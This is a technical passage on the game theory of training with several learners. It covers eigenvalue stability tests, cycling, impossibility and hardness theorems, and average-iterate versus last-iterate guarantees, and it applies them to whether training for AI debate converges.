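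Plain gradient descent with a constant step size should not be expected to settle at a fully mixed equilibrium, where the players randomise over all their actions. At such an equilibrium each player is indifferent between its actions, so its loss is flat in its own weights while the other players' weights are fixed, and every diagonal block of J is zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here their real parts add up to zero and cannot all be positive. At best the real parts are all zero, which leaves pure rotation, and finite steps then drive the players outwards, as they do in xy. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) bases its definition of a stable mixed equilibrium on the case where the real parts are all zero.

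### Equilibria that repel and resting points that are not equilibria

The diagonal blocks of J mainly determine whether a resting point is a local Nash equilibrium, because a player that moves alone is affected only by its own curvature, but whether the players settle there depends on the whole matrix. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) work out the consequences in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*. They use a slightly stricter definition, the differential Nash equilibrium, which is a resting point where each player's own curvature is positive in every direction.

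Their simplest family of games has one weight per player:

ℓ₁ = (a/2)x² + bxy,  ℓ₂ = (d/2)y² + cxy,  J = [a, b; c, d].

The origin is a differential Nash equilibrium when a and d are both positive. It attracts the players when a + d > 0 and ad > bc. Either property can hold without the other.

Take a = d = 1 and b = c = 2. If y is held at zero, the first player's loss is ½x², so its best choice is x = 0. Likewise, the second player's best choice is y = 0 when x is held at zero. The origin is therefore a global Nash equilibrium. But suppose y moves to −0.001. The first player's best response is now x = 0.002, the second player's best response to that is y = −0.004, and each later response is twice as large in magnitude as the one before.

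Gradient descent behaves similarly. The eigenvalues are 3 and −1. With η = 0.1, the part of the displacement along the line x = y shrinks by 30% per step, while the part along x = −y grows by 10%. From x = 0.001 and y = 0, the players reach roughly x = 6.9 and y = −6.9 after 100 steps. They converge to the equilibrium only if they start exactly on the line x = y, and a random start has zero probability of being on that line.

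Mazumdar and colleagues prove that this holds in general for smooth losses and sufficiently small steps. If J has eigenvalues with real parts of both signs at an equilibrium, randomly initialised players fail to converge to that equilibrium with probability one, even if they start inside an arbitrarily small ball around it.

Players can benefit from leaving an equilibrium. Both do in the worked game, where each has a loss of −(3/2)x² along x = −y. This is a potential game. Mazumdar and colleagues note that players who converge in such games reach a local minimum of the potential, which is also a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, both players have the loss xy, and the Nash equilibrium at the origin is a saddle of that loss. They conclude that a training method should not aim for local Nash equilibria at all.

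The result for two-player zero-sum games is more relevant to debate, and more encouraging. In these games, the blocks linking the players are B and −Bᵀ, which cancel in S and leave only each player's own curvature. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every differential Nash equilibrium therefore attracts the players if the steps are small enough. The blocks still cancel if each player adds a penalty that depends only on its own weights. But each player's own curvature is zero at a fully mixed equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

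The opposite failure does occur in zero-sum games. In the first section's example, f = −½x² + 2xy − (3/2)y², gradient descent converges to the origin although the minimiser could gain by moving alone. The Jacobian is [−1, 2; −2, 3], and both eigenvalues are 1. When x moves away from zero, y follows, which soon makes x's move unprofitable.

This attraction depends on the players' relative learning rates. If x's learning rate is k times y's, the first row of J is multiplied by k. The eigenvalues then have sum 3 − k and product k, so the origin attracts the players when k is below 3 and repels them when it is above 3. The losses are the same for every k, and the origin is still not an equilibrium. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) treats the general case, in which rescaling the gradients changes which resting points attract the players but doesn't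 move the points themselves. It finds that in potential games, rescaling cannot change whether an ordinary, non-degenerate resting point attracts the players.

Researchers disagree about how much these points matter. Mazumdar and colleagues regard attracting points that are not Nash equilibria as artefacts of the algorithm, with doubtful relevance to the game. Letcher and colleagues defend some of them, arguing that a player who left for an immediate gain would suffer once the other player responded. That may be a good reason to accept such a point in a GAN, but if a safety argument relies on a proof about Nash equilibria, the proof still doesn't apply there.

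The word "stable" needs care for the same reason. Balduzzi and colleagues call a resting point stable if S has no negative eigenvalue at or near it, which makes every stable point a local Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues require this only at the point itself, and also require J to be invertible, so a point they call stable may not be a local Nash equilibrium. The origin of xy is stable under both definitions, although plain gradient descent never settles there.

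The debate model from the previous section shows that players can settle while one of them still lies. The first debater lies with probability h, and the second refutes a lie with probability s. When refuting skill faded at a constant rate, the Jacobian was that of xy and the players never settled. If the skill instead fades in proportion to its level, which subtracts 0.2s from the gradient, the Jacobian becomes [0, 1; −1, 0.2]. Its eigenvalues have real part 0.1, and the players settle for any step size below 0.2. They settle at h = 0.1 and s = ½, where exploitability in the original game is only 0.05, yet the first debater lies in one debate in ten and half its lies succeed.

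### Cycles and noise

The players may also converge to a stable limit cycle, a closed path that draws them in from nearby. In xy, by contrast, the size of the orbit depends on where the players start. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system with a stable limit cycle, is the gradient dynamics of a two-player game. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is the gradient dynamics of a three-player game. Neither limit cycles nor chaos can occur in a potential game.

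Real training estimates gradients from samples, which makes the updates noisy. Mazumdar and colleagues find that limit cycles persist under this noise. Noise does push players away from unstable cycles and saddle points, but some Nash equilibria are saddle points, so players still fail to settle at them. The theorem about saddles requires that the noise average to zero and act in every direction, and that step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule.

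Worse, players can be drawn to a region that contains no resting point. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) constructs such regions in two-dimensional, almost bilinear problems with objectives close to xy. A broad class of algorithms can converge to these regions with probability arbitrarily close to one. Checking the Jacobian at every resting point of such a game would not show where training ends up.

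### Two controllers and one machine

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, looked for equilibria that training avoids in a standard problem from control engineering. Two controllers act on one machine, whose state z is a list of two numbers:

z(t+1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t).

(This A describes the machine and is unrelated to the antisymmetric part of J.) Controller i sets its input by a linear rule, uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and learns the two numbers in Kᵢ. Its loss is a quadratic penalty on the state and its own input, summed over time. The controllers weight the state differently, so the game is general-sum. Both use policy gradient, which is gradient descent on a policy's parameters.

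This case ought to be easy. Policy gradient reaches the optimum when there is a single controller. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that when there are several, every resting point is a Nash equilibrium, so the players can stop only at an equilibrium. One can also find an equilibrium without any learning, by solving a set of matrix equations, and then apply the test to it.

For each choice of the cost and input parameters, they drew 1,000 random matrices A and found an equilibrium of each resulting game, then computed J numerically at that equilibrium and checked its eigenvalues. Depending on the parameters, between 0% and 25% of the games had a Nash equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids. The share was at least 5% for every cost setting they tried with b = 0, where b governs how the second controller's input affects the machine. But they found no such games at one cost setting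 when they varied b between −0.5 and 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the first finding because that range includes b = 0. The experiment is better evidence that such games are easy to find than of how common they are.

They then trained the controllers in two of these games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium and using a step size of 0.05. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium were:

| Game | Eigenvalues of J at the Nash equilibrium |
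|---|---|
| First | 10.88, 2.02, −0.21, −0.06 |
| Second | 9.76, 0.54, −0.01 ± 0.08i |

In each game, the players left the equilibrium and converged to the same limit cycle from different starting points. A smaller step would not have prevented this, because an eigenvalue with a negative real part makes the equilibrium repel the players at any step size. The repulsion can be very slow. In the second game, the rounded eigenvalues imply that the distance from the equilibrium takes roughly a thousand steps to double, so a short run that started nearby would appear to have settled.

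In both of these games, the time average of the controllers' weights converged, but not to the equilibrium, and their average payoffs need not match the equilibrium payoffs. In xy with very small steps, by contrast, the average position over a lap is exactly the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest that averaging may fail in the two games because the equilibrium is a saddle and not merely the centre of a rotation, but they leave the question open.

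The result does not hold in zero-sum versions of the game, where local convergence is guaranteed. Later work on linear-quadratic games also suggests that the game's structure determines whether learning converges. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence for a different learning algorithm under a stability condition, and finds persistent oscillation in a game whose only equilibrium is locally unstable. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses the convergence of simultaneous policy gradient in games that are close to potential games.

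### Using the test on large networks

The linear-quadratic experiment required knowing an equilibrium before training. Nobody can compute the equilibrium of a debate game between language models, and if developers could, they would have little need to train for it.

If the players have settled, the point where training stopped evidently attracts them, but it may not be an equilibrium. A developer can still check this by examining the diagonal blocks. If a player's own block has a direction of negative curvature, that player could improve by moving alone, so the point is not even a local Nash equilibrium.

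This check covers only small changes, as the first section's example with two humps showed. You also cannot tell from the eigenvalues how close the players must start for the linear approximation to hold.

The other obstacle is the size of J, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights. But software can compute the product of J with a chosen vector v without writing out the matrix. This product is the rate at which the field changes as the weights move along v. Letcher and colleagues use two such products in their method, which adds about two extra rounds of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates the eigenvalues for a generator and discriminator empirically.

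Repeated multiplication by J reveals the largest eigenvalues first, but the ones that decide stability may be small. In the first linear-quadratic game, a search that stopped after finding 10.88 and 2.02 would have missed both negative eigenvalues.

Letcher and colleagues also describe a test that takes less computation, the sign of ξᵀJξ, which equals ξᵀSξ. With very small steps, the joint gradient shrinks when this value is positive and grows when it is negative. The value must be positive if S is positive definite and negative if S is negative definite. But the test measures S only along the current gradient, so a positive result doesn't rule out a negative one in another direction. In the xy game, ξᵀJξ is zero everywhere.

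## Check whether any learning rule can be guaranteed to converge

The Jacobian test describes what happens near one resting point. It doesn't show where the players go when they start far away, as they usually do in training. Some classes of game have a guarantee of convergence from every starting point, but a series of theorems rules out such a guarantee for games in general. However, each theorem depends on its own assumptions, several of which don't apply to debate.

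### Games with global guarantees

In a potential game, each player's gradient is the slope of one shared function φ with respect to that player's parameters, so results about gradient descent on a single loss also apply to the game. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) states conditions under which gradient descent on a single loss converges from any start to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The loss must be smooth, grow without limit in every direction and have isolated critical points. The step size must be below 2/L, where L bounds how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. If φ meets these conditions, the players converge, but possibly to a local equilibrium that is far from a global one.

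A game is strongly monotone if, for some μ above zero and any two settings of the weights w and w′,

(ξ(w) − ξ(w′)) · (w − w′) ≥ μ|w − w′|².

Equivalently, the symmetric part S of the Jacobian has no eigenvalue below μ anywhere. Each player's loss is then strictly convex in its own weights, so the game's single resting point is a global Nash equilibrium. Each step of simultaneous gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to this equilibrium by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L², which is below one when η < 2μ/L². For xy with the small penalties, μ is 0.1 and L² is 1.01, so the limit on η is 0.198, as in the previous section. Here convergence is guaranteed from any starting point, while the previous section's argument applied only near the equilibrium.

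In a convex-concave zero-sum game, the payoff f(x, y) is convex in x for every y and concave in y for every x. If the players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, an equilibrium exists. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) notes that methods using only gradients can approximate an equilibrium, with an error that falls polynomially in the number of steps. Plain simultaneous descent is not one of these methods, because the players spiral outwards when f(x, y) = xy, which is convex-concave.

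Letcher lists some narrower classes of games with guarantees, including zero-sum linear-quadratic games, but points out that they don't include GANs or most multi-agent systems. Games between neural networks are generally not strongly monotone or convex-concave, because the losses are not convex in the weights. A zero-sum game between networks is also not a potential game, unless each player's gradient is independent of the other's weights.

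### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

In simultaneous gradient descent, each player needs to know its own loss and the other players' current parameters, but not their losses. Economists call such a rule uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled rule reaches the Nash equilibrium in every game. Their proof doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the failure is due to the missing information rather than a particular way of learning.

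They assume the rule is smooth and deterministic, runs in continuous time, and depends only on the players' current strategies. They also require the equilibrium to attract the players in the strict sense of the eigenvalue test. Every game they consider has exactly one equilibrium, which should make convergence easier.

One version of the proof uses three players with two actions each. Each player wants to differ from the next, and the third wants to differ from the first. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise evenly. If the third player's payoffs change slightly, that player is indifferent between its actions only when the first player plays its first action with some new probability y, so the equilibrium moves to (y, ½, ½).

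A rule that converges in the altered game must keep the first player's probability fixed at that point. The first player's rule doesn't depend on the third player's payoffs, so it must also keep that probability fixed there in the original game. This is true for every y near ½, so the first player's speed doesn't depend on its own probability, and the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The same argument applies to the other two players. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts, as convergence requires.

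The previous section found the same row of zeros for gradient descent at fully mixed equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell show that using a different uncoupled rule does not remove the zeros. They also give a two-player example in which each player picks a point in a disc and, near the centre, wants to be at twice the other's position.

This theorem does not apply to debate. Its proof changes one player's payoffs while leaving the others' unchanged, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game because each player's payoff is the negative of the other's. A player that knows its own payoff function already knows its opponent's, so restricting it to an uncoupled rule takes away no information. The same holds for constant-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell confirm that uncoupled rules with guaranteed convergence exist for two-player zero-sum games and for two-player potential games.

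In general-sum games, developers can aim for a weaker guarantee instead. Some uncoupled rules converge to correlated equilibria, in which the players coordinate their actions through a shared signal. Others stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but leave its neighbourhood infinitely often, so a developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may do so while the players are outside it.

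### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not cover rules that take every player's payoffs into account. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) covers these rules too. It proves that in some games, every rule that turns the players' current mixed policies into the next ones fails to converge to the Nash equilibria from some starting points.

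The proof uses Charles Conley's topological theory, which relates the shape of an attracting set to the shape of the space around it. Suppose, for example, that the possible policies formed a disc and the equilibria formed its rim. No continuous rule can push every point out to the rim, because it would have to tear the disc somewhere in the middle. A rule can send every point to one spot on the rim, but then the rest of the rim doesn't attract the points near it.

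*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026; the last two also worked on the 2023 paper) explains how much the exact theorem depends on its assumptions. The theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence, under which some measure of progress must fall at every point that is not an equilibrium and take the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. Most people would have a weaker definition in mind, that every path ends at some equilibrium, and the rule that heads for one chosen equilibrium satisfies it.

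The proof also relies on a degenerate game with three actions per player. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed policy that uses k actions has more than k best responses among the opponent's actions. Almost all games are non-degenerate, in the sense that a small random change to a degenerate game's payoffs makes it non-degenerate. But designed games are often degenerate. The small debate model from earlier is degenerate because a first debater that never lies uses one action, and both refuting and not refuting are best responses to it.

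Debate between two players also avoids the topological obstacle, because the equilibria of a finite two-player zero-sum game form a convex set, which has no holes.

Milionis and colleagues prove a second theorem, about approximate equilibria. For a set of games with positive measure, no dynamic converges to the ε-equilibria when ε is small enough, so a randomly drawn game has some chance of being one of these. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), reports numerical results showing the same for every ε between zero and 0.09. Accepting a slightly inexact equilibrium therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem.

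### Convergent rules that nobody can compute cheaply

For non-degenerate games, Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that converge. The simpler one picks an equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it. The other divides the space of policies into slices and moves the players towards an equilibrium within each slice, blending the directions near the boundaries between slices. Both require knowing the equilibria in advance, so their usefulness depends on how hard an equilibrium is to compute.

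Computer scientists measure this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in PPAD can be reduced to finding a second end in an enormous maze of separate corridors without junctions. You start at one end of a corridor, and because every corridor has two ends, another end must exist. You can easily work out the next step at any point, but the corridor may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every maze. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, where "fast" means that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even with two players. Most researchers doubt that a fast method exists, although no one has proved that there isn't one.

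Biggar and colleagues show that one step of their simpler rule is as hard to compute as the equilibrium, because the step gives a line containing the equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. A step of their elaborate rule from a random point would show whether the game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard to decide.

They conjecture that this is unavoidable: if some rule converged to Nash equilibria in every game and each of its steps were fast to compute, then every problem in PPAD would have a fast solution. This doesn't follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because a rule could take exponentially many fast steps. They prove a weaker version, that if such a rule also came with an easily computed measure of progress, PPAD would equal CLS, a class within it that contains the problem of finding resting points of gradient descent. Researchers also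 consider that unlikely.

The full conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues give a reason to expect it to stay open for a while. They imagine a prover who tries to find an equilibrium by asking what the learning rule does at various points. An adversary can answer with tiny steps of a standard dynamic that the prover could have computed alone, then define the rule everywhere else so that the whole rule converges. The prover therefore learns nothing useful from the answers, which suggests that a proof would need to examine how the rule computes its steps.

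### Hardness when the game is zero-sum

Linear programming can quickly find an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game, even though Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general. But when the players adjust the weights of neural networks, the payoff is no longer convex-concave, so an equilibrium may not exist.

Daskalakis and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. The minimiser wants the two numbers to match and the maximiser wants them far apart, so at every pair at least one player gains by moving. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such a game has even an approximate solution is NP-hard.

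Daskalakis and colleagues therefore turn to a local target, a point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. Such points always exist if L bounds how fast the gradient changes and δ is below √(2ε/L). This target is very lenient because curvature changes the payoff by less than ε over so short a distance, so even a peak of the minimiser's own loss can qualify. Yet they prove that finding such a point is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem is in PPAD and is as hard as any other problem in that class.

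Their proof needs coupled constraints, under which one player's allowed moves depend on the other's position. Such constraints can make a problem hard almost by themselves. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that if the two players face different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even with a bilinear payoff. Two networks in training don't restrict each other's weights, so for several years these results left open whether ordinary adversarial training was hard.

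Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed that gap in February by proving PPAD-hardness when each player's range of allowed choices is independent of the other's. Earlier proofs about general-sum games had one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because the imitated player benefits from moving away from the imitator. The new proof instead builds a game that encodes a logical circuit. At any solution of the game, either all the gates work, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or a gate fails in a way that gives a solution to another.

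Three further results followed within eight months. In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) gave a lower bound that does not rely on unproved assumptions about PPAD. The bound is on the number of queries, each of which returns the payoff and its gradient at one point. A single player minimising its loss can reach an approximate resting point in about 1/ε² queries. With two opposed players, some games require a number of queries exponential in the number of weights, even if ε shrinks only polynomially as the number of weights grows. The bound applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing power between queries.

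In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. Such a payoff is linear in any single weight, but a player controls many weights that are multiplied by one another.

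*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) studies the case where each player controls a single number. It proves that min-max optimization in this case is at least as hard as any problem in CLS (continuous local search), and that a deterministic algorithm may need a number of queries proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error. This matters only when someone wants very high accuracy, since with two numbers a developer could search a fine grid. Large networks have too many parameters for grid search.

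These are worst-case results, and the games in the proofs are built to be difficult. Finding the global minimum of a single non-convex loss is also intractable in the worst case, yet networks train well. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is a fundamental reason for the trouble people have with GANs, but a worst-case theorem can't establish that. Gradient descent fails even on the game xy, which is easy to solve, so rotation could explain much of that trouble. The theorems do establish that nobody can justify a claim that two opposed networks will converge by citing a general guarantee. For a single network, there is a general guarantee of reaching an approximate resting point.

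### Games in which many algorithms cycle

Hardness results don't rule out slow convergence, but Letcher constructs games in which running an algorithm longer doesn't make it converge. He calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where every player's gradient is zero and almost never converges to a strict maximum, a point that all players could improve on by moving away in any direction. In his two-player example, both losses grow without limit far from the origin, and the only point where both gradients are zero is a strict maximum. A reasonable algorithm therefore almost always diverges to infinite losses or keeps moving forever.

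A simpler zero-sum example shows how this happens. The players control one number each, and the losses are

ℓ₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,  ℓ₂ = −ℓ₁.

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴).

This is positive within distance 1 of the origin, except at the origin itself, and negative beyond distance √2. The players therefore end up in the ring between these distances. The ring contains no resting point, so they circulate in it forever. Letcher proves that many other methods also fail to converge in this game when learning rates are small enough. These include alternating updates, extragradient, optimistic mirror descent and several methods in which a player anticipates its opponent's learning.

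The failure to converge is due more to the game than to the algorithms, as Letcher says, because no single pair of numbers is an equilibrium. If the players may randomise, however, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability. The opponent's number then averages zero, so a player's expected loss depends only on its own terms, x⁴/4 − x²/2, which are lowest at −1 and 1. The game is essentially matching pennies, and a player that can hold only one number at a time can't represent this equilibrium.

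An equilibrium in the weights doesn't guarantee convergence either. Letcher alters his first game only inside a tiny circle around the origin, making the origin a strict minimum that attracts players who start close enough. For any fixed way of initialising the players, he can bring the probability of failure as close to one as he likes by shrinking the circle. The games also rule out any general measure of progress, meaning a continuous function of the weights that falls at every step until the players stop.

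Hsieh and colleagues explain why changing the algorithm often makes no difference. With noisy gradients and steps that shrink on a suitable schedule, the algorithms they study all follow the same underlying continuous motion in the long run. They therefore share its attracting regions, including the regions without resting points described in the previous section. The ring in Letcher's zero-sum game is one such region. Letcher's own theorem, by contrast, covers constant step sizes and exact gradients.

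Neither result shows that real training behaves this way. Letcher leaves open whether such cycles arise in large GANs or multi-agent systems, where equilibria with wide regions of attraction might prevent them.

### How often random games fail to settle

One way to study typical games rather than worst cases is to draw the payoffs at random. Suppose two players each have n actions and every entry in the payoff table is an independent random number. Some of these games have a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. The rest have only mixed equilibria, where, as the previous section explained, plain gradient descent on the players' probabilities can't be expected to settle.

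The share of such games can be found by counting. In a zero-sum game, an entry is a pure equilibrium if it is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. The chance that a game has such an entry is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!. In a general-sum game with independent payoffs, an entry is a pure equilibrium if it is the best in its column for one player and the best in its row for the other. A similar count gives the second column of percentages.

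| Actions per player | Zero-sum games with no pure equilibrium | General-sum games with no pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 13% |
| 3 | 70% | 21% |
| 5 | 96% | 28% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 33% |

The share of random general-sum games with no pure equilibrium levels off at about 37%. Counting only games without a pure equilibrium understates how often learning fails to settle, because players may also cycle in a game that has one. The theory is strongest for zero-sum games, yet plain gradient descent fails to settle in nearly all random zero-sum games with more than a few actions.

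Learning can also fail to converge in simulations of random games. "Complex dynamics in learning complicated games" (Galla and Farmer, 2013) found that a standard model of reinforcement learning could converge to a unique point, settle at one of very many points, or become chaotic. "Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games" (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2019) studied cycles in which players who keep switching to their best replies eventually return to where they began. The prevalence of these cycles predicted when six learning algorithms would fail to converge, and the cycles dominated in games that were both complicated and competitive. "The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players" (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that the range of learning parameters with stable convergence shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

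Debates differ from random games in that similar arguments usually get similar verdicts, and that regularity may make learning easier. The random-game results are still a reason to expect cycling by default in competitive games with many options, and to ask for evidence that a particular game is an exception.

### Which results apply to which training game

A negative result about two-player zero-sum games also applies to general-sum games as a class, since zero-sum games are a special case. A negative result about two players also extends to three or more, because the extra players may have no influence on the game. The reverse doesn't hold, so which theorems matter to a developer depends on the number of players and how their payoffs are related.

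Debate with a fixed judge is a two-player constant-sum game. If the judge trains at the same time, it becomes a third player whose payoff need not oppose anyone's. A prover-verifier game with separate helpful and sneaky provers already has three players. Splitting a side between separately trained models also adds players. Two-player zero-sum games over policies are easy to solve, but *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete when each side is a team of two players who share a payoff but act independently. The result applies when the approximation error ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Whether a fast method exists for any fixed ε is still open.

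| Training game | What theory can guarantee | Negative results that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player constant-sum, over mixtures of policies | An equilibrium exists, and suitable methods find it in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table | None of the impossibility theorems; plain gradient descent still cycles |
| Two-player constant-sum, over network weights, as in debate | Convergence only under extra conditions, such as a payoff that is convex-concave in the weights | Min-max hardness (Bernasconi and Castiglioni; Bernasconi and colleagues on queries; Bernasconi and colleagues on quadratics; Kalavasis and colleagues); cycling (Letcher); attracting regions without resting points (Hsieh and colleagues) |
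| Two-player general-sum | Convergence in potential and strongly monotone games | All of the above, plus the limits on uncoupled rules (Hart and Mas-Colell), on all dynamics (Milionis and colleagues) and on rules with cheap steps (Biggar and colleagues, partly conjectural) |
| Three or more players | Convergence in potential and strongly monotone games | All of the above; being zero-sum no longer makes equilibria easy to compute, even with two teams of two |

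## Decide whether the guarantee covers the final policy or the average

The theory's best guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games over mixtures of policies, but for many methods with these guarantees, only the average iterate reaches equilibrium. Developers normally deploy the last iterate, so they need to know which of the two a theorem describes.

### Regret and the average policy

Most of these theorems are about regret, which compares a player with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff in a zero-sum game, and let xₜ and yₜ be the policies the players hold in round t. After T rounds their regrets are

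R₁ = maxₓ Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ),

R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y Σₜ u(xₜ, y).

A no-regret method is one for which R/T approaches zero, whatever the opponent does. When we add the two lines, the payoffs the players actually received cancel. Over mixtures the payoff is linear, so a policy's total against y₁, …, y_T is T times its payoff against the average policy ȳ. Dividing by T gives

maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

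The left side is the exploitability of the average policies x̄ and ȳ. If the payoff is convex-concave but not linear, "=" becomes "≤". Either way, the average policies of two no-regret players in a zero-sum game approach equilibrium. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) credits this result to Freund and Schapire (1999).

The derivation doesn't cover x_T, the policy held at the end. It also assumes that every player has low regret. Gradient descent achieves this when each player's loss is convex in the variables that player adjusts, but the loss isn't convex in the weights of a neural network.

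### Fictitious play and Shapley's game

The study of average play is older than the idea of regret. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her bound on the number of rounds is exponential in the number of strategies. As of 2018, according to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, nobody knew whether fictitious play converges quickly under natural tie-breaking rules.

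Even in Robinson's theorem, only the frequencies converge. In matching pennies, each player's policy in any given round is to play heads or tails with certainty, so its exploitability is 2, the maximum, however close the frequencies are to one half.

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a general-sum game in which the frequencies don't converge either. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a simple version. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player scores a point if the numbers match. The column player scores a point if its number is one higher than the row player's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with equal probability.

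Suppose both start with 1 and keep their current number when there is a tie. After round 1, the column player expects another 1 and moves to 2. The row player follows only once it has seen more 2s than 1s, which happens after round 3. The column player then stays at 2 until the row player has played 2 more often than 1, and so on:

| Rounds | Row player | Column player | Length of run | Who scores |
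|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Column |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Row |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Column |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Row |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | 19 | Column |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | 29 | Row |
| 75–118 | 1 | 2 | 44 | Column |

Each switch requires outweighing a longer history than the one before, so the runs keep growing, eventually by a factor of about 1.47 each time. The frequencies never settle. After 641 rounds, at the end of the twelfth run, the row player has played 3 in 61% of rounds, and the exploitability of the average policies is 0.29. The exploitability at the end of each run levels off near 0.28.

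Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, confirms by simulation that the runs lengthen, but argues that the failure depends on where the players start. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Paths that start near the equilibrium spiral away from it towards a six-sided cycle, and later work found the cycle surprisingly robust. Jordan's game, which has three players with two actions each, behaves the same way.

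### Low regret in general-sum games

The players in Shapley's game have very little regret. After those 641 rounds, the row player has 257 points, and its best fixed number would have earned 263. The column player has 384, and its best fixed number would have earned 390. In a zero-sum game, regrets this small would bring the exploitability of the averages down to 12/641, or about 0.02. Here it is fifteen times higher, because the derivation relies on the two players' payoffs cancelling, and in Shapley's game they don't.

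In a general-sum game, low regret does guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions such that no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before the draw. In Shapley's game, the players' joint history comes close to such a distribution. Somebody scores in every round, whereas at the Nash equilibrium nobody scores in a third of rounds. This depends on the players' choices being coordinated in time. A developer would lose that coordination by averaging each player's policy separately and letting the averages play each other.

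A coarse correlated equilibrium can also consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some other action whatever the other player does. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows this with a coordination game. Suppose two players each get a point if both choose A or both choose B. Add inferior copies, A⁻ and B⁻, which count as A and B but always give the player who uses them a score 0.1 points lower than the original would. If a coin toss decides whether both play A⁻ or both play B⁻, each gets 0.9 points. A player who instead committed in advance to A or to B would match only half the time and average 0.5, so the coin-toss arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

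*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) extends the point to learning by showing that, in some games, players can approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at the fast rate of 1/T while every player uses a strictly dominated strategy in every round. The proof uses adversarially chosen no-regret algorithms, and many ordinary ones do abandon dominated strategies. But they do so because of some property other than low regret, so a developer can't rule out the bad outcome by citing low regret alone.

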